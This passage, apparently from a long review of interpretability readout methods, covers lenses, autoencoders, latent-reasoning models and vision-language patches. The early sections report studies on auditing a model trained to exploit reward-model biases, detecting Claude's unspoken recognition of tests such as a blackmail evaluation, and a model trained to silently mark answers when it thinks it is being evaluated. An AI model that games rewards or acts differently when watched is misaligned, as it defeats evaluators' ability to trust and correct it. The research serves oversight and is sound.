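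When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. The autoencoder gave them no further benefit. It did help agents that could also search the data from later training stages, because they tended to look for the cause in that later data. The output of autoencoders for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while the output for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

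The Jacobian lens also returned "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from reward models. Nanda is very impressed by this result, but points out that such narrow training can make a model represent the subject of its training all the time, which would make that subject easier to find than in an ordinary model.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared auditing agents that had different tools. Nanda reports that agents with the Jacobian lens did moderately better than those with sparse autoencoders. Compared with agents that had natural language autoencoders, they did about as well on some cases but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. Nanda isn't sure why, but suggests that single words may describe reward hacking poorly. Nanda also isn't confident that all the reference answers are correct, since some depended on natural language autoencoders, which would give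 agents with that tool an advantage. The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to build and run, so even equal results would count in its favor.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognizes a test without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, described the activation at each one, and had another model look for signs in the descriptions that Claude recognized a test. One such description was enough to flag the transcript. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

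$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts, but in practice it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work. Both were conversations about designing tests. The rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Claude had never mentioned a test.

The rule also missed suspicions that Claude stated openly. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a text search did. Random sampling often skipped the short passage where Claude wrote that it was being tested, and even descriptions of neighboring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. A flag rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that Claude suspected a test 20% of the time, and the researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

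As a further check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The flag rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were within the noise. This is consistent with Claude having become less suspicious, but a description could also mention a well-known benchmark simply because the prompt resembles it. The researchers then found that adding a vector for "this is a test" to Claude's activations raised the flag rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Part of this effect is expected, because the verbalizer was reading activations that the researchers had just changed to include the idea of a test.

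Donnelly and colleagues wanted a label for each transcript that didn't depend on any interpretability method. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training suppressed mentions of tests or the symbol in the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

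| Prompts | Answers with § | Answers with § when the system prompt announces an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They measured how often an answer with the symbol scored higher than one without it; guessing would give 50%. None of the methods reliably beat chance.

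The table suggests one reason to be cautious about this result. Without an announcement, the model adds the symbol mostly to questions that look like an exam and seldom to safety tests. A lens score built from words such as "evaluation" might therefore miss the thought that a question came from a quiz. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the probes were trained on reasoning in which the base model remarked that a question seemed to come from a quiz, and they were also unreliable. The researchers also built every method on the base model and applied it to the retrained one, and the training that removed talk of tests may have weakened the directions these methods read. An auditor would face similar problems with a model whose training had discouraged such talk. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, which are the obvious next method to try.

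### Readouts as monitors

Few studies so far have made comparisons with the transcript alone. In the test described earlier, of a Qwen model that silently follows hints, the Jacobian lens beat a word-count classifier, but by too little to meet the tester's own standard. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons partly by their Jacobian-lens readouts and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is the better choice when someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

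Readouts are more useful when investigators don't know what to look for. Nanda would run the Jacobian lens early in an investigation and treat signs of unspoken suspicion as moderate evidence, not proof. That seems right for natural language autoencoders too, and the Russian replies show how the rest of an investigation can proceed. The autoencoders are also practical only for selected passages of long transcripts, because they generate about 500 tokens of description per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

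Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to read activations outside audits, to catch misbehavior as it happens in training and deployment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read its text can catch less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

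## Models that reason in vectors instead of text

A latent reasoning model leaves even less text for a monitor to read, because it writes nothing until the answer. It computes a vector at each step instead of writing the step out as an ordinary reasoning model does, and feeds that vector back to itself as the next input. The main attraction is speed, since reasoning in text can take thousands of tokens per question. Most attempts to interpret such models have used two designs, Coconut and CODI.

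### One problem in both forms

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses a problem in which Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A model that reasons in text writes 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

After each token, an ordinary model uses its final-layer activation $h_t$ to choose the next token, and then takes that token's embedding as its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the choice of token:

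$$\text{next input} = g(h_t).$$

In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged, while in CODI it is a small two-layer network. A special marker starts the latent steps, usually six, and another switches the model back to text.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and training gradually replaces those steps with vectors. CODI learns to reason in text and in vectors at the same time, and training pushes its activations at the answer to match across the two.

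Anyone can still apply the logit lens to a latent vector. But the model never outputs the top token, so the vector doesn't have to resemble a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found these tokens in a Coconut version of GPT-2 Small:

| Vector | Tokens near the top | Matching part of the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | The numbers in 10 × 3 |
| 2 | 30 | Its result |
| 3 | An end marker, "whereas" | None |
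| 4 | 5, 8 | The numbers in 5 × 8 |
| 5 | 40 | Its result |
| 6 | 30 | One of the numbers in 30 + 40 |
| 7 | 70 | Its result |

### How often the solution appears

To measure how typical this successful example is, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that starts at the answer and works backward, looking for the numbers in each step among the top ten tokens of earlier vectors. They ran it on about 1,200 grade-school problems, using Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B.

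When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a complete valid solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 and 65–71% of those from the other three models. When every number had to come from the vectors, the figures fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8–17% for the others. Most of the models therefore seem to store results rather than whole equations, and signs such as + and × rarely appear.

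As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to other problems, and the best of five was found only 2–8% of the time. But those solutions mostly contain numbers that aren't in the question, while some of the real solution's numbers are, which makes it easier to find. Under the search rules, a correctly answered one-step problem even passes automatically. Wrong solutions built from the same question, such as 10 × 8 = 80, would be a harder control.

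A second method works without a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each vector as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each by editing the question. For example, if the 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should turn it into 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three edits per step had to change the number as predicted, and for 67% when all three had to. It found solutions for wrong answers much less often, so failing to find one is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong.

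The method works only on problems whose numbers are all different and are each a single token, which left 460 of the 1,319 test problems. It shows only that the number in the readout depends on the question, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the answer depends on that number.

### Whether the models need the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also cut the latent reasoning short to see whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic puzzles it almost never did, even with no latent steps. Coconut's advantage on such puzzles more likely comes from training on worked solutions than from exploring many paths at once in its vectors, which was its developers' explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer directly, after reasoning in text, or after latent steps. On the puzzles, accuracy with direct answers was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with latent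 steps.

On arithmetic, cutting the steps did change the answers. But in the four models trained to answer directly, with latent steps, and with written steps, latent steps beat direct answers by 5.9 points in one model and 0.9 in another, and did slightly worse in the other two. Written steps beat latent steps in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model may therefore depend on its vectors partly because it never learned to answer without them.

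Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) report in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that removing the vectors cut a GPT-2 Coconut model's arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. But a variant whose training kept returning to other stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without the vectors, perhaps because it went back to writing out its steps.

Aswal and colleagues also trained a control model with Coconut's curriculum, but they replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed learned tokens. Correct intermediate results appeared in the control's readouts more often than in CODI's, so finding them is not evidence that a model reasons through its feedback loop. The control may still compute with these results, since its later positions can attend to earlier ones.

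Patching gives better evidence that the vectors matter for arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem and replaced some of its activations with those from another. In Coconut and CODI, replacing the activations at all the latent positions recovered the other problem's output more fully than replacing those at the question did. On logic puzzles, replacing the activations at the latent positions had no effect.

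### The two lenses on CODI

An earlier experiment with the Llama version of CODI traced the effect to particular numbers. On three-step problems, the logit lens showed the first intermediate result at the third vector and the second at the fifth. The experimenters then replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate result as the original problem, and fell when they had a different one. Replacing the fifth vector sometimes produced the answer that the new number implied.

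This is good causal evidence, but all the problems came from 20 templates with the same structure. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI on longer chains of calculation. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the model stored the intermediate results of short chains, but not the middle ones of longer chains, and computed the last step only when it gave the answer.

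A later experiment applied the tuned lens to a problem about a team of 3 that recruits 5 members, after which each current member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed 8 and 16, the correct intermediate results. A tuned lens trained on text also returned 10, which the experimenter treated as the final answer. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is just 3 + 5 + 2. If the model did answer 10, the tuned lens detected its output early, as it tends to, and the logit lens showed two correct intermediate results that don't lead to that answer. If the model answered something else, the 10 may have been misleading.

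### Are the vectors faithful to the reasoning?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call latent vectors faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each problem, they compared the latent vectors with the activations at the end of each step when the model reasons in text.

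One test measures whether the two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement across problems. If the rows of $Z$ are latent vectors and the rows of $C$ are written-step activations, both with their averages subtracted, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Z^\top C\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F\,\lVert C^\top C\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation and scale. In another test, a trained linear map predicted the written-step activations from the latent vectors, and its predictions had a cosine similarity 0.61 higher than the unmapped vectors did. In the last test, the top token from the unembedding matched the written step 38% of the time, which is better than chance.

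All three tests measure correlation. Both sets of vectors come from the same question, so they could resemble each other only because both encode its numbers. The baseline for the linear map is also weak. Suppose every written-step activation has 3 units along a direction common to all of them and 1 unit specific to the step. A map that returned the common direction for every latent vector would have a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, with each activation. A constant guess and latent vectors from a control model would be more informative baselines.

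The intervention results count against calling the vectors "faithful". Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting them from another problem changed 2.5%, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Targeted edits changed up to 24.1%, but the most effective edit moved a vector in whichever direction made the correct answer more likely, which can work regardless of what the vector represents. The evidence supports calling the vectors compressed and correlated with written steps, but most answers didn't depend on them.

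### Codes that decode to text

An overlapping team tried to build readability in. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, turn each written solution into an image and use a document-reading encoder to compress it into a few vectors. They replace each vector $h_i$ with the nearest of 10,000 learned code vectors $c_k$:

$$a_i = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i + \epsilon_i - c_k \rVert,$$

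where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise that helps bring more of the codes into use. The codes join the language model's vocabulary, so the model learns to produce them as it would produce words, and a separate decoder learns to turn them back into text. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. It also rewards codes whose decoded text leads a second model to the correct answer.

The codes are far shorter than written reasoning but less accurate. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

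| Test | Direct answer | Codes | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug (grade-school problems) | 27.4% | 62.2% | 83.1% |
| GSM-Hard (similar problems, larger numbers) | 9.2% | 19.3% | 52.3% |
| SVAMP (reworded problems) | 69.4% | 72.3% | 82.9% |
| MultiArith (simpler problems) | 86.3% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Average length of reasoning, in tokens | 0 | 5.4 | 105.1 |

Chang and colleagues report that the codes beat earlier latent methods, but their figures for those methods look low. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they report 43.4% for the codes and 13.3% for CODI, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 56.0% for CODI. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained on written solutions of very different lengths, but it leaves the ranking in doubt.

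Chang and colleagues did not test swapping one code for another, but stopping the codes after four steps lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points. The model therefore depends on its codes, though the decoded text may still misdescribe what they do. One problem asks how many years it takes to profit from a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and yields over two million lemons a year at $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplies $90 by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. The model correctly answers 1, which doesn't follow from these steps. Chang and colleagues attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the decoder, but the text would still have misled someone checking the model's reasoning.

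*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) includes a stricter test of a different model with a built-in decoder for its latent steps. On about half the questions, the decoded text contained every correct intermediate result in order. The researchers then tested the model on pairs of problems that differ in an intermediate value. The decoded text usually changed to the new value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in earlier latent models. This is encouraging, but changing the question can affect the decoded text and the answer separately. Swapping only the latent steps while keeping the question fixed would rule that out.

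### Units trained to be readable

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* takes another approach, in ordinary language models that don't use latent reasoning. Each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, $A$ and $B$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It computes either $A \times B$ ("both") or $A \times (1-B)$ ("A without B"). To make the detectors decisive, training penalizes values $v$ near the middle of the range:

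$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance},$$

where $\mu$ is the detector's average value. A detector that is 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A detector that is always 1 also has a penalty of 0, although it conveys nothing about the input.

After training, only 2% of the feed-forward detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input, and the model predicted text much worse. Training for readability had produced units that were easy to read but useless. Penalizing detectors whose variance fell below 0.003 fixed most of the damage. Letting each unit learn how closely to behave like a conventional one then raised the share of useful detectors to 78%. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a conventional one, although the evidence comes from single training runs of models with 125 million parameters.

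Training made the detectors decisive but did not make them correspond to words. The logit lens matched only 38.7% of the feed-forward units to a nameable category, and adding a learned lens raised this to 65.3%. Concepts that have no single word for them tended to spread over many units.

The study tested edits by changing a unit so that it promoted a chosen word. In the later half of the model, these edits disturbed unrelated predictions 52 to 184 times less than in a conventional model. The study also set one unit to detect "king" and "France" together, and the unit responded only when both were present. But units that decoded to words were, if anything, worse places to edit. The most prominent activity was a poor guide to what the model used. In one late layer, a single pattern dominated the activity of the "both" units, but restoring that pattern alone recovered only 3.7% of the performance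 lost by removing the units.

### Drift away from word directions

Coconut and CODI start from models trained on text and learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors still resemble words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary readouts may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Readouts could also fail after long training that rewards only correct answers, because that reward does not depend on whether the vectors resemble words.

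There is some evidence of drift, most of it indirect. Aswal and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that latent reasoning can become unstable as it scales up, with vectors growing more alike and moving away from the vocabulary. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by up to 49 points. The same move changed CODI's share by at most 8 points. These models differ in much more than their amount of latent training, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against drift.

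How a model learns latent reasoning may matter more than its size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe research in which small models trained from scratch explored many paths at once on logic puzzles, while fine-tuned models did not. A vector that combines many candidates would be hard to summarize with its top word.

The vectors may also stay near words because a pretrained model's first layer was trained on token embeddings, so it may handle a fed-back vector better if the vector resembles one. Chang and colleagues found that latent reasoning worked better in models that use the same vectors for input and output tokens, which fits this idea. Further training could weaken the effect by adapting the first layer to other vectors.

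None of these studies followed one model through increasing amounts of latent training. Researchers could do so by saving copies of the model during training and measuring, in each copy, how highly the correct intermediate results rank and how much swapping the vectors changes the answer. If the ranks fell but swaps kept changing the answer, the model would still be reasoning in its vectors, but no longer along word directions. If swaps stopped changing the answer while the ranks stayed high, the model would no longer be using the vectors, even though they would still be readable.

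## Image and sensor data described with words

In a vision-language model, too, the language model reads vectors that are not tokens. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector $v_i$ for each. A connector, which can be as simple as one matrix, maps these vectors into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then receives

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_n,\; e_1, \dots, e_m\,], \qquad p_i = \text{connector}(v_i),$$

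where $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the embeddings of the question's tokens.

Developers can build such a model by training only the connector on captioned pictures, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. This training doesn't require $p_i$ to be near the embedding of any word. Patches are still convenient for testing a lens, because anyone can look at the picture and check the word. They also usually come before the question, and a position can attend only to earlier positions. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that a patch's activation therefore contains information only about the image.

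### Three sets of anchors for the same patches

Krojer and colleagues trained connectors for nine models, combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 from images alone. The study also covered six published models with up to 72 billion parameters. It matched the activations at each patch to the tokens' input embeddings, to their unembedding vectors, and to activations of words in real sentences. The last method is LatentLens, from February 2026, which works as follows:

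1. Run about 3 million short descriptions of pictures through the language model. Store the activations of their tokens at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between a patch's activation and every stored activation, whichever layer it came from.
3. Return the words with the highest similarity, along with the phrases they came from.

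A patch showing part of a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 judged 100 patches per model and layer. It received the image, with a box around the patch and its neighbors, and the five best words, and counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word fit. On 1,020 examples, it agreed with the researchers' judgments 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

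| Anchors | Patches judged interpretable, 15 models | Variation among the nine trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 32% | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3, under 20% with Qwen2 |
| Unembedding vectors (logit lens) | 24% | Under 25% in early layers; 60–80% in late layers with OLMo |
| Words in sentences (LatentLens) | 68% | 60–85% at almost every layer |

With Qwen2, LatentLens found words for most image patches, but a researcher who tried only the input embeddings would have concluded that most patches could not be described in words.

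Some of the logit lens's failures occur because it predicts the next word instead of describing the patch. For one patch in a picture of printed text, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", a sensible guess at the word after "couch". Other failures come from directions in the vectors that have little to do with the picture. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens returned commas and words like "a" and "in" for patches in late layers. After the researchers removed a component common to text, it returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

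Krojer and colleagues found that the tuned lens scored lower than the logit lens on three of the four models they tried. For OLMo with CLIP, the tuned lens scored 25% and the logit lens 34%. *VisLens* (2026) reports a more successful example, in which the model had answered that no person was present in a picture, but the tuned lens returned "pants", "trousers" and "black" from early activations of the relevant patches. This single example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't conflict with the low averages.

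LatentLens also misses some interpretable patches. It found only 33–35% of patches interpretable in the published models LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reads patches through certain attention heads instead, and its method scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B under the same kind of judging. So a low score is weak evidence that a vector has no meaning words could express.

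### What the captions contribute

LatentLens changes two things at once. Its reference vectors come from words in context, and those words come from descriptions of pictures. Such descriptions are full of colors, clothes and furniture, which are more likely to fit a photograph by chance than the code fragments and pieces of words common in a model's vocabulary. The judging was also generous, because a word could count if it described something elsewhere in the image.

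An early stage of training gives an idea of how much luck matters. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, the connector for OLMo with CLIP had learned very little, yet LatentLens still found 12% of patches interpretable. If the five words are independent and each fits by chance with probability $p$, then

$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 0.12,$$

which makes $p$ about 2.5%. By the end of training the share was 71%, so luck accounts for only a small part of it. The researchers could separate the two changes by limiting the input embeddings to the roughly 27,000 tokens that occur in the descriptions. If the score stayed low, the context would be responsible for the improvement.

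There is some evidence that context matters. Patch vectors at the language model's input were most similar to text activations from later layers, often layer 8 or 16. By layer 4, the similarity of text tokens to their own input embeddings had often fallen below 0.4, while the similarity of patches to their own input vectors mostly stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. Patches seem to enter the model in a form that text reaches only after several layers, which would explain why a word's input embedding is a poor match.

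*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) argues that a readout through the unembedding matrix can't show whether the meaning came from the image encoder or the language model added it, so the study uses input embeddings as anchors. LatentLens offers another solution because it can read the patch vectors before the language model's first layer, when only the encoder and connector have processed them.

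The number of descriptions made little difference. With 1% of the stored activations, LatentLens found 67% of patches interpretable in three of the models, compared with 72% for the full set. With 0.1%, it found 58%. The test did not vary the subject matter of the collection, and Krojer and colleagues expect worse results on specialized scientific images.

Retraining a connector from a different random seed barely changed the share of interpretable patches, but on average only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. The new words usually had similar meanings, so the general theme is more reliable than any single word. The same is true of natural language autoencoders.

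To find an object's color, *Encoded but Unused* limits the anchors to the values in one category, such as yellow, red and blue. This keeps out commas and code, but it also assigns one of these colors to a patch that has none of them.

None of these percentages measures whether the language model uses what the lens finds. Models with DINOv2 wrote much worse captions than the others, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8, although their patches were about as interpretable. Krojer and colleagues tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable patches to compare the effects, but considered the results too preliminary to publish. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* does report an intervention, in which editing the part of the activation that its method reads made Qwen3-VL describe an ant as an iPod.

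### A picture as a weighted sum of words

Lists of nearest words tend to include several that match for the same reason. A photograph of a dog may match "leash" simply because "leash" and "dog" have similar vectors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, make the words compete instead. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors, and the text encoder can therefore supply an anchor for any phrase. SpLiCE uses 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in captions. With their vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$ and the image's vector as $z$, it solves

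$$\min_{w \geq 0}\; \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights. The first term favors a close reconstruction. The second makes every unit of weight costly, which drives most weights to zero and usually leaves 5 to 20 words.

Suppose there are only two words, "leash" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Inner products (dog, leash) | Weights at $\lambda = 0.25$ | Weights at $\lambda = 0.6$ |
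|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone, (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 0.6 | 0.75, 0 | 0.40, 0 |
| Dog on a leash, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96, 0.8 | 0.59, 0.19 | 0.36, 0 |

The inner product gives "leash" a substantial score for both pictures, while SpLiCE with the smaller penalty includes the word only for the second picture, which shows a leash. With the larger penalty, SpLiCE omits the word there too, so an object can be in a picture even when its word is missing from the description.

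The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP's vectors for a word and for the same word after "not" have an average cosine similarity of 0.87, so a negative weight on "tiger" doesn't mean "not a tiger". When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the reconstructions improved slightly, but the readouts often included words for things that weren't in the picture.

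CLIP's image and text vectors also occupy different regions. Pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as do pairs of captions, but pairs of an image and a caption average about 0. Bhalla and colleagues found that this gap prevents a positively weighted sum of word vectors from representing an image, so they subtract the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescale each result to length 1. When they decomposed the average image vector, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup", which suggests that the subtraction mainly removes the information that the input is a photograph.

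The rebuilt vectors were not very close to the originals. Measured by cosine similarity, they were often no closer than vectors rebuilt from 15,000 random vectors. They worked much better for classification, in which CLIP compares an image with phrases such as "A photo of a dog". Accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on a set of scenes and from 92% to 83% on a set of everyday objects. Bhalla and colleagues think that most of what the reconstruction loses is unrelated to meaning.

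SpLiCE misses some of the information in CLIP's vectors because its vocabulary lacks the words for it. Many ImageNet categories, for example, are animals without a short common name, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the category names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, which shows that CLIP's vectors already contained information about these species.

The words describe both the picture and CLIP's associations with it. For ImageNet's kimono category, "doll" was among the seven most common concepts, though every picture showed a real person. When the researchers set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell by one percentage point. However, this edit changes only the reconstructed vector, and CLIP's original vector may encode glasses in the part that the reconstruction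 leaves out.

### When an anchor is only a class label

Text vectors can also be targets in training. Trinh (2026), in *Generative Latent Alignment for Interpretable Radar Based Occupancy Detection*, uses radar to detect whether someone is in a room, which protects the privacy of older people better than a camera. A network compresses each radar image into a vector $\mu$ from which a decoder has to rebuild the image. Trinh adds two anchors, $t_0$ and $t_1$, which are CLIP's vectors for a sentence about a radar image of an empty room and one about a radar image with a person present. A learned matrix $W$ carries $\mu$ into CLIP's space, where anchor $k$ gets the score

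$$s_k = \tau\,\frac{(W\mu)\cdot t_k}{\lVert W\mu\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}.$$

The number $\tau$ sets how sharply the scores separate, and it starts at 10. Training uses the true label to raise the correct anchor's score relative to the other anchor's.

This is an ordinary two-class classifier that does not use the meaning of the sentences. Rotating both anchors with a matrix $R$ and replacing $W$ with $RW$ leaves every score the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and inner products. Any two sentences whose vectors are the same angle apart could therefore reach the same training loss, including the original two in reverse. If Trinh had assigned "empty room" to the occupied rooms, the system could have learned to return that sentence for them with equal confidence.

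Trinh nevertheless concludes that the content of the prompts matters. With prompts about clouds and icebergs, a heat map of the regions that influenced the score no longer highlighted the person. But changing the prompts may also have changed the angle between the anchors. At the starting value of $\tau$, the two scores can differ by at most 4.5 if the anchors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and by at most 8.9 if it is 0.6. A change of that size could easily affect training. The evidence is also only a handful of example images, so the difference in the heat maps could be ordinary variation between runs.

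An anchor is more informative than the label if it also works for something training didn't label. One could test this by recording two people in the room and checking whether the radar vector moves toward a sentence about two people. A result from Krojer and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would. When they trained a connector only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, the share of interpretable patches fell by 34 percentage points, and the words that still fitted were a few generic ones such as "upper" and "background".

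### One rotation between two models

Two models could represent the same concepts with different directions, and comparing their vectors entry by entry would not reveal this. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) looked for a rotation that aligns the models' vectors. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that models trained on different kinds of data converge on one representation of the world.

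In this November 2026 study, each word $t$ has a J-lens vector in each model, $v_t^A$ and $v_t^B$. For an image classifier, a class takes the place of the word. After subtracting each model's average vector, Murphy and Brostow choose the rotation that minimizes

$$\sum_t \lVert R\,v_t^A - v_t^B \rVert^2$$

over some of the words, and test it on others. (If the models have different numbers of dimensions, $R$ acts as a rotation only on the part it can match.) A perfect fit is possible only if every pair of words has the same inner product in both models. The method therefore compares relations between words, such as whether "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "carburetor".

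These relations agreed fairly well across 23 language models from five families. Late layers averaged 0.78 on the CKA scale from the previous section, where 1 is a perfect match. The unembedding vectors alone reached 0.64, so a good deal of the agreement is present without the Jacobian.

The rotation also worked for transferring word vectors into models that process images. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text. They rotated the result and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. Qwen3-VL-2B's answers then identified an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across 24 such pairs of objects and four language models, the new object appeared only in the edited half 92% of the time, about as often as with a real photograph of it. On whole images, the rate was 87%. GloVe vectors, which are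 derived only from counts of which words occur together, reached 51% after their own rotation, so much of the effect doesn't require a language model as the source of the vectors.

Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so the agreement could come from that training. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers trained only on numbered categories. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold, but measured in logits, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector. In the other direction, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase was shared by closely related categories, and the intended category rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The vectors transferred between these models therefore carry mostly information about the general category, and less about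 the specific one.

When the researchers added a simple classifier to DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the models' J-lens vectors matched those of language models less well than when the encoders had random weights. Yet DINOv2's patches did well under LatentLens after a connector was trained on captions. How close an encoder looks to language can therefore depend on the anchors and on the training that connects it to them.

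If the rotation works, it shows that the two models relate the tested words to one another in similar ways, and that a direction from one model has a predictable effect in the other. It doesn't show that the models recognize the things those words name in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues found that "desert" appears much more often in the word lists for camels than for kangaroos in a standard image collection. A classifier trained on such pictures might recognize camels partly by the sand. Its vector for "camel" could still be near the one for "llama" and far from the one for "toaster", as in a language model, and the rotation would fit. Finding out what the vector responds to would require comparing its readings on camels indoors and on empty deserts.

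## Concept vectors in image classifiers

A researcher can test whether a network uses sand to recognize camels by defining "sand" with pictures instead of a word. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method. It finds a direction that separates the activations of pictures showing the concept from those of random pictures, then checks whether a small step in that direction makes the class more likely. Unlike SpLiCE, it doesn't need a text encoder. The paper's best-known example tests whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras.

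### From pictures to a score

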